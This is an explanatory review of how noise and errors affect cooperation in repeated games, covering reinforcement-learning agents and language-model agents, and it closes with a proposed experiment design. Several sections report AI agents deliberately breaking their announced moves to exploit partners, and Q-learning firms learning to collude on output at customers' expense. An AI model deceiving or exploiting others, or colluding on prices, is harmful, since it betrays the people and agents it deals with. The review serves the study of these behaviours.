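Choosing cooperation over defection costs her (1 − 2ε)c on average. If the partner plays tit-for-tat and the game continues, it also raises the chance that he cooperates in the next round by (1 − 2ε)². Let w be the share of tit-for-tat players among the partners who put her in this situation. If she goes back to cooperating afterwards, her gain from cooperating now is

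(1 − 2ε)[δ(1 − 2ε)wb − c].

| Error rate | Share playing tit-for-tat (w) | Gain from cooperating, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −2.00 |
| 0.01 | 14% | −0.99 |
| 0.05 | 46% | 0.80 |
| 1/8 | 68% | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 81% | 0.42 |
| 0.35 | 86% | −0.06 |

Raising the error rate has two opposite effects. More of the defections that Ana sees come from tit-for-tat players who made an error or were responding to one of hers, which makes cooperating more worthwhile. But her choice also has less influence on what her partner does next. The first effect is stronger at low error rates and the second at high ones, so forgiving is most worthwhile at intermediate rates. If Ana plays enough games, her estimates will reflect this without her calculating it or knowing what her partners intended.

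If every partner played tit-for-tat, w would be 1 in every situation, and the gain would not depend on what the partner had just done. An agent that trains against tit-for-tat therefore learns to cooperate unconditionally, or to defect unconditionally if the gain is negative, rather than to play tit-for-tat itself. This helps to explain a result that Ueda builds on, about two players who take turns learning the best reply to each other. Among deterministic rules that look back one round, only Grim, win-stay-lose-shift and constant defection can be the best reply to themselves in every situation. Ueda proves that pairs using these rules remain in equilibrium when the players can remember more rounds.

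Win-stay, lose-shift is the only one of the three strategies that both cooperates and recovers from errors. According to Zheng and colleagues, it also sustained cooperation between two Q-learning agents in one study. Those agents cooperated at a high rate only if they updated their estimates slowly and weighted future rewards heavily.

### Exploration during training

A Q-learning agent occasionally makes a random move to find out what it would earn. To its partner, this exploration can look like noise, because both can produce an unexpected defection. Zheng and colleagues describe a study in which agents explored in 1% of rounds. Because a random move in a two-action game matches the preferred one half the time, exploration changed only about 0.5% of their moves. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence about how agents would behave in a game where the computer changes one move in eight.

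Exploration also affects learning differently from errors imposed by the game. When an agent explores, it records the move it made and credits the reward to that move. If the game changes a move and the agent can't observe the change, the agent credits the reward to a move that never took effect. Researchers usually reduce exploration during training and can switch it off afterwards, whereas the game's errors continue. Agents that stop fighting once exploration ends therefore may not have learned to forgive.

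### Judging a partner by results

In a video game, no single button press counts as cooperating, and a player may not see what the other player does. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) therefore introduces an agent that ignores its partner's moves and uses only its own rewards.

They first trained two policies, which are complete rules for choosing moves. Two agents that each received only their own points learned a selfish policy, and two that each received the sum of both players' points learned a cooperative one. During a real game, the agent also simulates a batch of games between two cooperative players and another in which a cooperative player meets a selfish one. The simulations show how much it should have earned by now in either case. Its threshold is

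(1 − λ) × (a low percentile of earnings between cooperators) + λ × (average earnings against a selfish partner),

where λ sets how lenient the agent is. If its total so far is above the threshold, it follows the cooperative policy, and otherwise the selfish one. In one game, the researchers used the 10th percentile and λ = 0.05. The low percentile allows for bad luck and for partners whose way of cooperating differs slightly from the agent's own.

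For very long games, they use a simpler threshold based on average rewards and prove two results. If the partner always cooperates, both players end up with the average reward from mutual cooperation. If the partner keeps the agent's average below the threshold, the partner earns no more in the long run than from mutual defection. The proof covers a large class of games but requires that a pair of policies has the same long-run average reward wherever the game starts. The agent does not punish a partner who takes a little extra but leaves the agent's average just above the threshold.

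The simpler rule shows what can go wrong early in a noisy prisoner's dilemma. With b = 8, c = 2 and ε = 1/8, Ana expects 5.25 points a round from mutual cooperation and −0.75 if she cooperates with a defector. With λ = 0.05, her threshold is 4.95. In the table, both players use this rule, and the only error turns Ben's intended cooperation in round 3 into defection.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
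|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's move | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Ben's move | C | C | **D** | C | D | D |
| Ana's average so far | 6.00 | 6.00 | 3.33 | 4.50 | 3.60 | 3.00 |
| Ben's average so far | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.67 | 4.50 | 3.60 | 3.00 |

Ana defects in round 4 because her average has fallen below 4.95. Her defection lowers Ben's average too, and from round 5 both defect. Neither average can recover, since mutual defection earns far less than the threshold. The first of the two results does not rule this out, because it assumes that Ben always cooperates. If he did, Ana would defect twice, reach an average of 5.2 and forgive him. A partner can speed up this recovery by giving the agent extra reward, much as a contrite player makes reparation. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize".

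Either of two changes would have prevented the conflict. With λ = 0.5, the threshold would have been 2.25 and Ana would not have reacted. If Ben's accident had come in round 8 or later, her earlier earnings would have kept her average above 4.95. Ana becomes more tolerant the longer a good relationship lasts, although she has no belief about Ben's character.

### Fish, Pong and rare large losses

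Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the agent in larger environments. In Fishery, two players on opposite sides of a lake cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, but they grow and swim to the other side, where they are worth 3. Cooperating means leaving the young fish for the partner. The agent cooperated with cooperators and with copies of itself, and it soon stopped selfish partners from taking full advantage of it.

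In the researchers' version of the video game Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so the pair does best when nobody scores. They used this game to compare the new agent with their earlier method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which needs to see the partner's moves. When the partner departs from the cooperative policy, the earlier method estimates how much the partner stands to gain and adds this to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the method plays selfishly for long enough to cancel the partner's gains.

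A third game, Risky Pong, kept the expected payoffs the same but made the losses rare and large. A player who conceded a point lost 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise lost nothing.

| | Pong: own rewards | Pong: partner's moves | Risky Pong: own rewards | Risky Pong: partner's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy of itself | 0 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| Score against a selfish partner, compared with playing selfishly | −4.6 | −5.2 | −12.2 | −3.1 |
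| What a partner gains by cooperating instead of playing selfishly | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the agent that watched only its own rewards did as well as an earlier method that watched its partner's actions, and it needed much less computation. In Risky Pong, it reacted too late. After a selfish partner had scored ten times, there was still a 35% chance that the agent had lost nothing. Over 1,000 time steps, partners earned more by exploiting this agent than by cooperating with it. The earlier method protected itself better because it reacted to a move's expected harm before any harm occurred, but it scored worse when paired with copies of itself.

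Peysakhovich and Lerer call the earlier method intention-based because it evaluates a visible move by its expected effect. The method does not detect whether the partner chose that move, so if a computer had changed it, the method would have counted the accident against the partner. Neither agent faced flipped moves in these experiments.

### Price wars that fade

A reward can also be low when nobody has defected. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) placed two Q-learning agents in a market where they chose how much to produce, from 70 to 105 units in 15 steps. The price was their total output subtracted from 290 or 310, with equal probability. Each agent saw the price but not the other's output.

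Cooperation between the two firms means keeping output low, which benefits them at their customers' expense. If they competed, each would produce 100 units and earn 10,000 on average. If they colluded perfectly, each would produce 75 units and earn 11,250 on average. When each produces 75 units, the price is 160 if demand is strong and 140 if it is weak. If one firm raises its output to 95 when demand is strong, the price is also 140, so the other firm cannot tell the deviation from weak demand.

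The table shows how much of that possible gain the agents achieved.

| | Fixed demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see each other's output | 84% | 80% |
| Agents see only the price | 90% | 76% |

With random demand, hiding the outputs reduced the gain by less than four percentage points. But the agents needed a lot of practice. Each session ran until neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, and in the version published the following year, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) add the condition that agents have enough time to finish learning. After a million periods, the agents were exploring only about 2% of the time, but demand stayed random throughout, so these results reflect persistent noise.

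The agents remembered only the last price, which should have made it hard to end a punishment. In the economic theory behind the experiment, firms start a price war when the price falls too low and stop after a set number of periods. An agent with one period of memory cannot count periods, and its own punishment keeps the price low. The agents solved this by learning graded responses, producing more when the last price was lower. The price recovered slightly after the first punishment, so the next was milder, and output gradually returned to its earlier level.

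To confirm that this was punishment, the researchers forced a trained agent to raise its output once while holding demand constant. The other agent responded by producing more, and then both returned to their earlier outputs. The response was weaker when demand was strong, because the price then fell only to a level that weak demand could also produce. The agents had no concept of an accident, but they had learned to respond less to ambiguous evidence. They still punished each other after a fall in demand that neither had caused. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) had earlier found a similar finite punishment and gradual return among agents that competed on price.

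Graded punishment requires more than two actions, because a player who can only cooperate or defect cannot defect a little less each round. Generous tit-for-tat achieves something similar with only two actions by retaliating only some of the time.

### Noise that hides the game

More noise can sometimes produce more cooperation, and forgiveness is not always the reason. In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, Barfuss and Mann (2021) studied two agents that faced either a prisoner's dilemma or a Stag Hunt each round, with equal probability. Each agent saw a noisy signal of which game it was in and remembered no earlier rounds. Barfuss and Mann calculated the course of learning as if each agent averaged over unlimited experience before each change in strategy.

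When the signals were accurate, the agents learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. A little noise lowered their rewards, because they also defected in Stag Hunts they mistook for dilemmas. But above a critical level of noise, always cooperating became stable. An agent that can hardly tell the games apart has to choose one action for both, and in a Stag Hunt, cooperating with a cooperator earns more than defecting.

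The benefit disappeared if only one agent had poor signals. That agent learned to cooperate in both games, and the better-informed one exploited it in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither agent remembered the other's moves, so none of this was reciprocity. The result gives no reason to expect hiding a partner's intentions to increase cooperation.

### Learning-aware agents and tests with flipped moves

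The studies of Fishery and Pong, the two-firm market and the hidden game date from 2017 to 2021. Another line of work, begun in 2018, studies agents that account for their partner's learning. *LOLA*, the first such method, includes the effect of an agent's actions on its partner's next update. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that LOLA's designers were surprised when its agents arrived at tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners had kept defecting.

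A more recent method, Advantage Alignment (2025), also works with more than two agents and in environments that they see only in part, according to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026). It relies on the advantage of a move, which is how much better the move is than what the agent would do on average. For two players, the agent learns from

own advantage now + βγ × (own past advantages, discounted) × (partner's advantage now),

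where β sets the strength of the second term. If things have recently gone well for the agent, this term favours moves that help its partner, and if they have gone badly, moves that hurt the partner. Like Peysakhovich and Lerer's agent, it repays outcomes. An accidental defection would presumably count against the partner, but less and less as it receded into the past.

An agent can also influence a partner's learning to exploit that partner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), agents that faced an initially uncooperative partner had to reward cooperation for longer before they could exploit the partner.

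How learning-aware agents cope with flipped moves is largely untested, but Mahadew and Shock tested ordinary learning under flipped moves in 2026, using their baseline agent. Unlike a Q-learning agent, it plans ahead, but it cannot see intended moves either. Like their intention model, it cooperated more under noise when it learned slowly. The next table shows how often two copies of this agent cooperated with each other when planning three rounds ahead, with each figure averaged over five games of 1,000 rounds.

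| Error rate | Updates every 5 rounds | Updates every 50 rounds | If both always chose to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 64% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 8% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.15 | 7% | 46% | 72% |

The faster learners did slightly better without errors, but when one move in twenty was flipped, their cooperation collapsed while the slower learners kept most of theirs. A test without errors would therefore have favoured the design that handles errors worse. Slow updating protects a pair's cooperation much as leniency does, because a single accidental move changes an agent's behaviour little before more evidence arrives.

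These figures come from a game with two actions, where one flipped move turns full cooperation into full defection. In Pong or Fishery, cooperation takes a long series of small moves, and reversing one would often make no difference. To create a comparable accident in these games, an experimenter would have to replace cooperative play with selfish play for long enough that the partner notices the loss.

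## Language-model agents under noise

A Q-learning agent starts without a strategy, but a large language model has already learned several from its training text. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that models seemed to recognise the repeated prisoner's dilemma even when it was disguised, for example as a negotiation over trade rules, and responded with strategies from game theory. Such strategies can still fail under noise. Tit-for-tat, for example, handles errors badly when both players use it. To study how models respond to errors, researchers have flipped moves, told a model that its partner makes mistakes, chosen the partner's defections themselves, and let agents apologise or announce their plans.

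### Programs that models write in advance

Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies in words, which GPT-4o then turned into programs. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompts. The Default prompt described the game directly. The Refine prompt also asked the model to criticise its strategy and rewrite it, and the Prose prompt presented the game as a real-world scenario. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the noisy matches, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

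The table gives average points per round. The last two columns are the earnings of aggressive programs when they met cooperative ones.

| | Two cooperative programs, no errors | Two cooperative programs, 10% errors | Aggressive against cooperative, no errors | Aggressive against cooperative, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Default | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.09 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4o, Refine | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.57 | 2.47 |
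| GPT-4o, Prose | 2.82 | 2.74 | 2.29 | 2.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 2.99 | 2.07 | 1.42 | 1.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 2.86 | 2.05 | 2.18 | 2.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 2.64 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 2.42 |

For comparison, two players who always choose to cooperate average 2.89 points at this error rate. Two generous tit-for-tat players with q = 1/3 average 2.74, and two tit-for-tat players average 2.25. GPT-4o's cooperative programs did better than tit-for-tat, and with the Prose prompt they matched generous tit-for-tat. Claude's cooperative programs from the other two prompts earned close to 3 points without errors, but with errors they earned less than two tit-for-tat players or two players who toss coins.

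Most of the cooperative and neutral programs started by cooperating and then roughly followed tit-for-tat, so errors would have set off the usual echoes. Claude's programs averaged only 2.07 points, so they must also have spent more time in mutual defection than tit-for-tat players do. Willis and colleagues estimate about half of all rounds, which is slightly too high. Errors alone make two players' moves differ in at least 18% of rounds, so at that average score both players can have defected in at most 42%.

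Claude's programs coped much better with noise when the model was given the Prose prompt. Willis and colleagues suggest that the model makes more allowance for accidents when it imagines a real situation. But with that prompt its aggressive, cooperative and neutral programs also became hard to tell apart, with every pairing earning between 2.19 and 2.53 points under noise. Claude may have written much the same moderately forgiving program whatever attitude the prompt specified.

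The models wrote their programs before the first round, so the errors affected only the programs. The paper doesn't say whether the prompts warned the models about errors. If they didn't, the results show how well strategies meant for an error-free game perform under noise, and a model that knew about the errors might have written a more forgiving one.

### How noise helps aggressive programs spread

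Willis and colleagues also used a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a small population, to test which attitude would take over if successful players multiplied. The process starts with 12 players, each with a fixed attitude. Every player plays every other player, using a program drawn at random from the 25 for its attitude. One player is then copied, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. Each player's chance of being copied is proportional to its total score. These steps repeat until all 12 players have the same attitude.

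If every attitude earned the same, each would take over with a probability equal to its initial share. Aggression would take over 33% of the time in a balanced population, with four players of each attitude, and 67% of the time in a biased one, with eight aggressive players and two of each other kind. Selection favours aggression if it takes over more often than this, and disfavours it if it takes over less often.

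The next table shows the first step for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Default programs in a balanced population. The average scores and the chance of copying come from the payoffs Willis and colleagues report for each pairing.

| | No errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average points per round, aggressive | 1.47 | 1.51 |
| Average points per round, cooperative | 2.41 | 1.87 |
| Average points per round, neutral | 2.43 | 1.92 |
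| Chance that the first player copied is aggressive | 23% | 29% |
| Populations that became entirely aggressive | 4% | 15% |

Noise barely changed the aggressive players' earnings, but it helped them by lowering everyone else's, because the cooperative and neutral programs retaliated against one another's accidents. A small change in the chance of being copied adds up over dozens of steps.

Noise increased the share of aggressive outcomes in 11 of 12 comparisons across the two models, three prompts and two starting populations. Willis and colleagues suspect that noise masks aggression. Without errors, a partner who breaks a run of cooperation is surely trying to exploit you, but errors weaken the case for retaliating, so a restrained aggressor may escape punishment. In Jervis's terms, this would be a deterrence failure. The payoffs give that explanation some support for the Prose prompt,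 where aggressive programs earned about 0.2 points more against cooperative ones once there were errors. For Claude's other two prompts, the much larger change was that cooperative programs earned 0.8 to 0.9 points less against each other, which is a spiral failure.

### The same test on newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, running each Moran process 500 times instead of 100. The table shows the percentage of populations that became entirely aggressive.

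| | Balanced, no errors | Balanced, 10% errors | Biased, no errors | Biased, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Default | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Prose | 5 | 28 | 32 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Refine | 23 | 29 | 59 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Default | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prose | 24 | 40 | 65 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Refine | 21 | 36 | 56 | 73 |
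| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Default | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Prose | 19 | 36 | 60 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Refine | 27 | 32 | 62 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Default | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Prose | 12 | 31 | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Refine | 4 | 25 | 28 | 60 |

Noise made aggressive outcomes more common in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. The increase ranged from 5 to 23 percentage points in balanced populations and from 3 to 48 in biased ones, though some of the smallest increases could be due to chance.

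Most of these results moved towards the figures that chance alone would produce. The average share of aggressive outcomes rose from 13% to 29% in balanced populations, where chance would give 33%, and from 42% to about 65% in biased ones, where it would give 67%. So noise mostly removed the disadvantage that aggressive programs had without errors, and rarely gave them an advantage. The clearest exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Prose prompt, at 40% and 77%. (The paper's text counts two combinations above 67% in the last column, but its table has three.)

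This also explains why some combinations hardly changed. With the Refine prompt, the aggressive programs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned over 90% as much as the cooperative ones even without errors, so the cooperative ones had little advantage to lose. Zúñiga Bolívar measures robustness by how far the share of cooperative outcomes falls, and by this measure Claude with the Refine prompt is the most robust. But with errors it became aggressive in 29% of balanced populations, compared with 24% for the Default prompt, which he rates as less robust.

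There is no good evidence that newer models write strategies that cope better with noise. On the same measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost about 6 points on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 13, but the difference is not statistically significant. Among OpenAI's models, the newer one lost more, with GPT-5.4 Mini losing 15 points and GPT-4o losing 6. The two studies also used different models to write the code. Willis and colleagues used GPT-4o for every program, while Zúñiga Bolívar used a model from the same company as the one that had written the strategy. He drew only one set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt. Running the selection process 500 times shows how much chance affects the results for that set, but not how different another set would have been.

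### Telling a model that partners make mistakes

In other experiments, the model chooses each move itself. Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, in ten-round games. The payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0, and the prompt gave the number of rounds. In one test, GPT-4 played a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every later round. It did much the same when the researchers renamed the options, used dollars instead of points or changed the cover story.

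They then told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, an idea they took from Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, and GPT-4 started cooperating again. The game itself contained no errors, so the result shows that what a model is told about errors can affect its play even if none occur. But the article doesn't report how often GPT-4 cooperated after the change. The added sentence may also have worked as a hint that forgiveness was the expected answer, without changing how GPT-4 interpreted the defection.

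Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 unforgiving, but its refusal to cooperate could also be exploitation. The partner defected in the first round and never retaliated afterwards, so GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting from the second round on, and would have earned only 72 by forgiving at once. When the researchers told it what the partner would do, it defected in all ten rounds and earned 95. But against a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated throughout, although defecting would have raised its score from 80 to 100. It seems to have taken advantage of a partner only after the partner defected, or when it knew the partner would. The two motives would have been easier to separate if the partner had responded to GPT-4's defections by defecting, because exploitation would then no longer have raised its score.

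Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move before choosing its own had a smaller effect. In games against 195 people, it slightly increased how often both sides cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but people's average scores stayed about the same.

### How models respond to a defection

Experimenters can also control the partner's defections and observe the response. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) had three older models play 100 rounds against partners that defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving as long as the partner defected less than 30% of the time, and they cooperated more than people typically do. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the partner always cooperated.

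A partner who defects at random in 12.5% of rounds behaves exactly like one who always intends to cooperate in a game with an error rate of 1/8. The two forgiving models therefore tolerated roughly the level of defection that a player in a noisy game would have to tolerate. But their partners did not react to their moves, so forgiving a defection always lost points and could not restore cooperation, and Llama 3 earned more points by defecting.

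Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described a single previous round to a model and asked for its next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. This gives the model's probability of cooperating after each outcome. These probabilities are a complete rule for a player who looks back one round, so they can be used to work out how the model would do against any partner.

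They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with no errors. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. The table shows how many times out of 50 they cooperated after each of the other outcomes. The last column gives the long-run cooperation rate when two players both follow the model's rule and the error rate is 0.05. It was calculated from these answers with the four-state Markov chain introduced for tit-for-tat.

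| | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected | Cooperation with a copy, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 49 | 28 | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 27 | 50 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 21 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |

(For GPT-5, Pal and colleagues give only the 27 and describe the rule as lying between win-stay, lose-shift and another rule called Forgiver. The other two figures are the ones on which those rules agree.)

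Without errors, a pair using any of these rules would keep cooperating once it had started, so an error-free game between copies could not distinguish Llama's rule from GPT-4o's. With errors, the two rules lead to very different results. GPT-4o's rule is a version of Grim, so after an error, two players using it cooperate again only if both do so by mistake. Llama's answers resemble generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.26, and its rule does about as well as win-stay, lose-shift.

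Claude's rule is Forgiver, which defects only after the partner alone has defected. It does not end an echo when players move at the same time. Suppose Ana and Ben both use it, and Ana defects by mistake in round 3. In round 4, Ben retaliates and Ana cooperates. Because only Ben defected in that round, Ana retaliates in round 5 while Ben cooperates. They keep alternating until another error occurs, as tit-for-tat players would. Forgiver improves on tit-for-tat because its players return to cooperation immediately if they ever both defect, but they still spend half of all rounds in an echo.

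These figures hold only if the models would give the same answers in a game with errors, which Pal and colleagues did not test. The answers might change, since Llama switched to Grim when the prompt gave a probability that the game would end after each round.

Two of the models came closer to the more sophisticated remedies when the prompt described the last two rounds instead of one. Llama was willing to cooperate unless its partner had exploited it twice in a row, which resembles tit-for-two-tats. (The paper also lists Llama among the models that always defect after being exploited, apparently by mistake.) GPT-5 was willing to cooperate after being exploited if it had exploited its partner in the round before, as a contrite player would. If Ana had followed this rule in round 5, the echo would have ended there.

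### Apologies and compensation

A player using contrite tit-for-tat can express regret only through its moves, but a language model can also apologise in words. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, examined when models apologise and what they do next. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, each paired with a copy of itself.

The researchers told both agents how a round had ended, for example that one had defected and the other had cooperated. Each agent decided whether to apologise and could write a message of up to 30 words. After seeing each other's decisions and messages, both chose a move for one more round. In some conditions, the prompt also described an earlier round and who had apologised after it.

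According to the prompts, the agents had chosen their moves, so an agent could not use an apology to excuse a move as an accident. Unlike with the messages in Arechar and colleagues' experiment, the partner could learn nothing new from an apology about the round just played. The apology could only suggest what the sender would do next.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when only their partner had. Mistral apologised nearly every time its partner had exploited it. If both sides apologise regardless of who defected, an apology cannot help them agree on who started a conflict. Claude's apologies depended strongly on what had happened before. After exploiting its partner, it apologised about 70% of the time if both had apologised in the earlier round, but only 23% of the time if it alone had apologised.

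The next table covers cases where one agent exploited the other and then apologised. The first two columns of figures are for apologies in words alone. The other two come from a second experiment, in which an apologising agent could also offer compensation by taking over some of its partner's penalty points.

| | Apologiser cooperates next | Partner cooperates next | Apologies with compensation | Both cooperate after compensation |
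|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini reliably cooperated after apologising. Claude cooperated more often after apologising for exploiting its partner (73%) than when it had not apologised (41%). Mistral's apologies were a much less reliable sign of cooperation. After both agents had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it had not.

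Many partners of GPT-5.5 and Gemini defected after receiving an apology that proved sincere in practice. The apology may still have worked, because under contrite tit-for-tat the partner also defects once before cooperation returns. Ufeoshi and colleagues ended each game after one further move, so their results don't show whether these defections were a single round of punishment or the start of a longer conflict.

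With Gemini and GPT-5.5, both agents always cooperated after compensation. Exploitation gave the defector no penalty and the partner 10 penalty points, so a transfer of 5 would make them equal. Gemini transferred 5.0 points on average and GPT-5.5 transferred 4.4, which the partners may have accepted as full or nearly full reparation. Claude transferred only 3.7 on average. Without compensation, both Claude agents cooperated in 9 of 16 cases, and with it they did so less often. The agents chose when to compensate, so these differences don't show the effect of compensation. GPT-5.5 failed to compensate only once, so its results with and without compensation can hardly be compared.

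The agents sometimes mixed up the two options in their messages. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection. Anyone who read only the moves would see what followed as a broken promise, but the agent may have confused the labels.

### Broken announcements

Agents can announce a move beforehand as well as apologise for a defection afterwards. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, and then chose its actual move. The announcements were not binding, and the agents saw one another's actual moves afterwards.

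The researchers used six games. The Diner's Dilemma is the closest to the prisoner's dilemma. Five people split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Each earns 3 points if they all order the cheap meal and 2 if they all order the expensive one.

How often agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Across the six games, the rate ranged from 0% to 62% for Claude, from 15% to 97% for GPT-5.2 and from 10% to 99% for Llama. In the games with the highest rates, more than 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the agent's private plan. Judging by what the agents wrote, most of these therefore appear to have been deliberate.

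Agents that broke an announcement were not always exploiting someone. In groups of a single model, GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke nearly all their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, so counting lies alone would not distinguish the two groups. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive meal and earned 2 points each, while the Llama agents announced the expensive meal, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99.

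Honesty did not always lead to cooperation either. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, both models began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they still ordered the expensive meal but announced it truthfully. The agents' ratings of trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5 as they learned to believe each other's announcements, but they had no more reason to cooperate than before, and their earnings stayed at 2 points.

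An agent that trusted announcements did much worse in mixed groups. A lone Llama agent ordered the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. It earned 0.82 points a round to their 2.37 among four GPT-5.2 agents, and 0.02 to their 2.62 among four Claude agents. The gap lasted from the first round to the tenth, although Llama saw each broken announcement and rated the others' trustworthiness after every round. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others.

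An agent like this would be easy to exploit in a noisy game, where a partner could defect and blame the computer. Shi and colleagues did not test this, because their game carried out every move as chosen. They also never showed an agent's private plan to the others. The other language-model experiments described above did not combine flipped moves with shown intentions either, so none is a counterpart to Rand and colleagues' experiment with people. An experimenter could show a model's chosen move as easily as a person's. Showing its private plan would be less conclusive, since Shi and colleagues caution that a plan is itself text the model produced and may not reflect how it reached its decision.

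## Designing an experiment that separates misperception from exploitation

An experimenter could run Rand and colleagues' experiment with artificial agents instead of people. The design proposed below mostly combines parts that researchers have already tested separately.

### Six conditions and two extra tests

In the main games, two copies of an agent play each other without errors, with errors and hidden intentions, or with errors and shown intentions. The experimenter runs all three versions at benefit-cost ratios of 1.5 and 4, with the continuation probability of 7/8 that Rand and colleagues used. The two versions with errors also use their error rate of 1/8. Any plans that agents write before choosing stay private.

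When players react to each other, it is hard to tell which one caused a conflict, so two extra tests replace one player with a simple program. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) lists 13 such programs, including the two needed here.

In the accident test, the program plays tit-for-tat and responds only to moves that took effect. The game makes both players cooperate for four rounds, then turns the program's cooperation in round 5 into a defection. In the no-punishment test, the program chooses to cooperate whatever the agent does. The experimenter runs both tests with intentions hidden and with intentions shown.

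### What each explanation predicts

| | If the agent misreads accidents | If the agent exploits its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation in the accident test | Common when intentions are hidden, rare when shown | About the same in both |
| Length of the conflict that follows | Shorter when intentions are shown | About the same in both |
| Chosen defections after mutual cooperation | Rare in both | Persist when intentions are shown |
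| Chosen defections in the no-punishment test | Rare throughout | Increase as they go unpunished |

Overall cooperation in the main games can't separate misperception from exploitation, because showing intentions might raise it in either case. An agent that passes off deliberate defections as accidents can't do so once its partner sees what it chose, so it may start to defect less. In the no-punishment test, the agent faces no penalty when its partner sees its choice, so it lacks this incentive.

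The experimenter can also ask the agent what it believes about its partner. An agent that defects because it misreads its partner should hold a wrong belief, such as that a tit-for-tat player always defects, while an agent that is exploiting its partner should hold a correct one.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports both misperception and exploitation in one small reasoning model. The model played 30-round games without action noise against five simple programs. The researchers cut off its written reasoning after each sentence and asked the model, in separate questions, what kind of partner it faced and what move it would make. As mutual defections built up against tit-for-tat, the model increasingly mistook its partner for a constant defector and so kept defecting. Against a partner that always cooperated, it tended to defect once it had recognised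 this. In one such game, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23.

A finding of misperception or exploitation therefore applies only to an agent's play with a particular kind of partner. Some wrong beliefs come from limited information rather than faulty reasoning. The model was given only the last ten rounds, and if both players defected in all ten, a partner playing tit-for-tat looks the same as one that always defects.

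### Visibility changes incentives as well as beliefs

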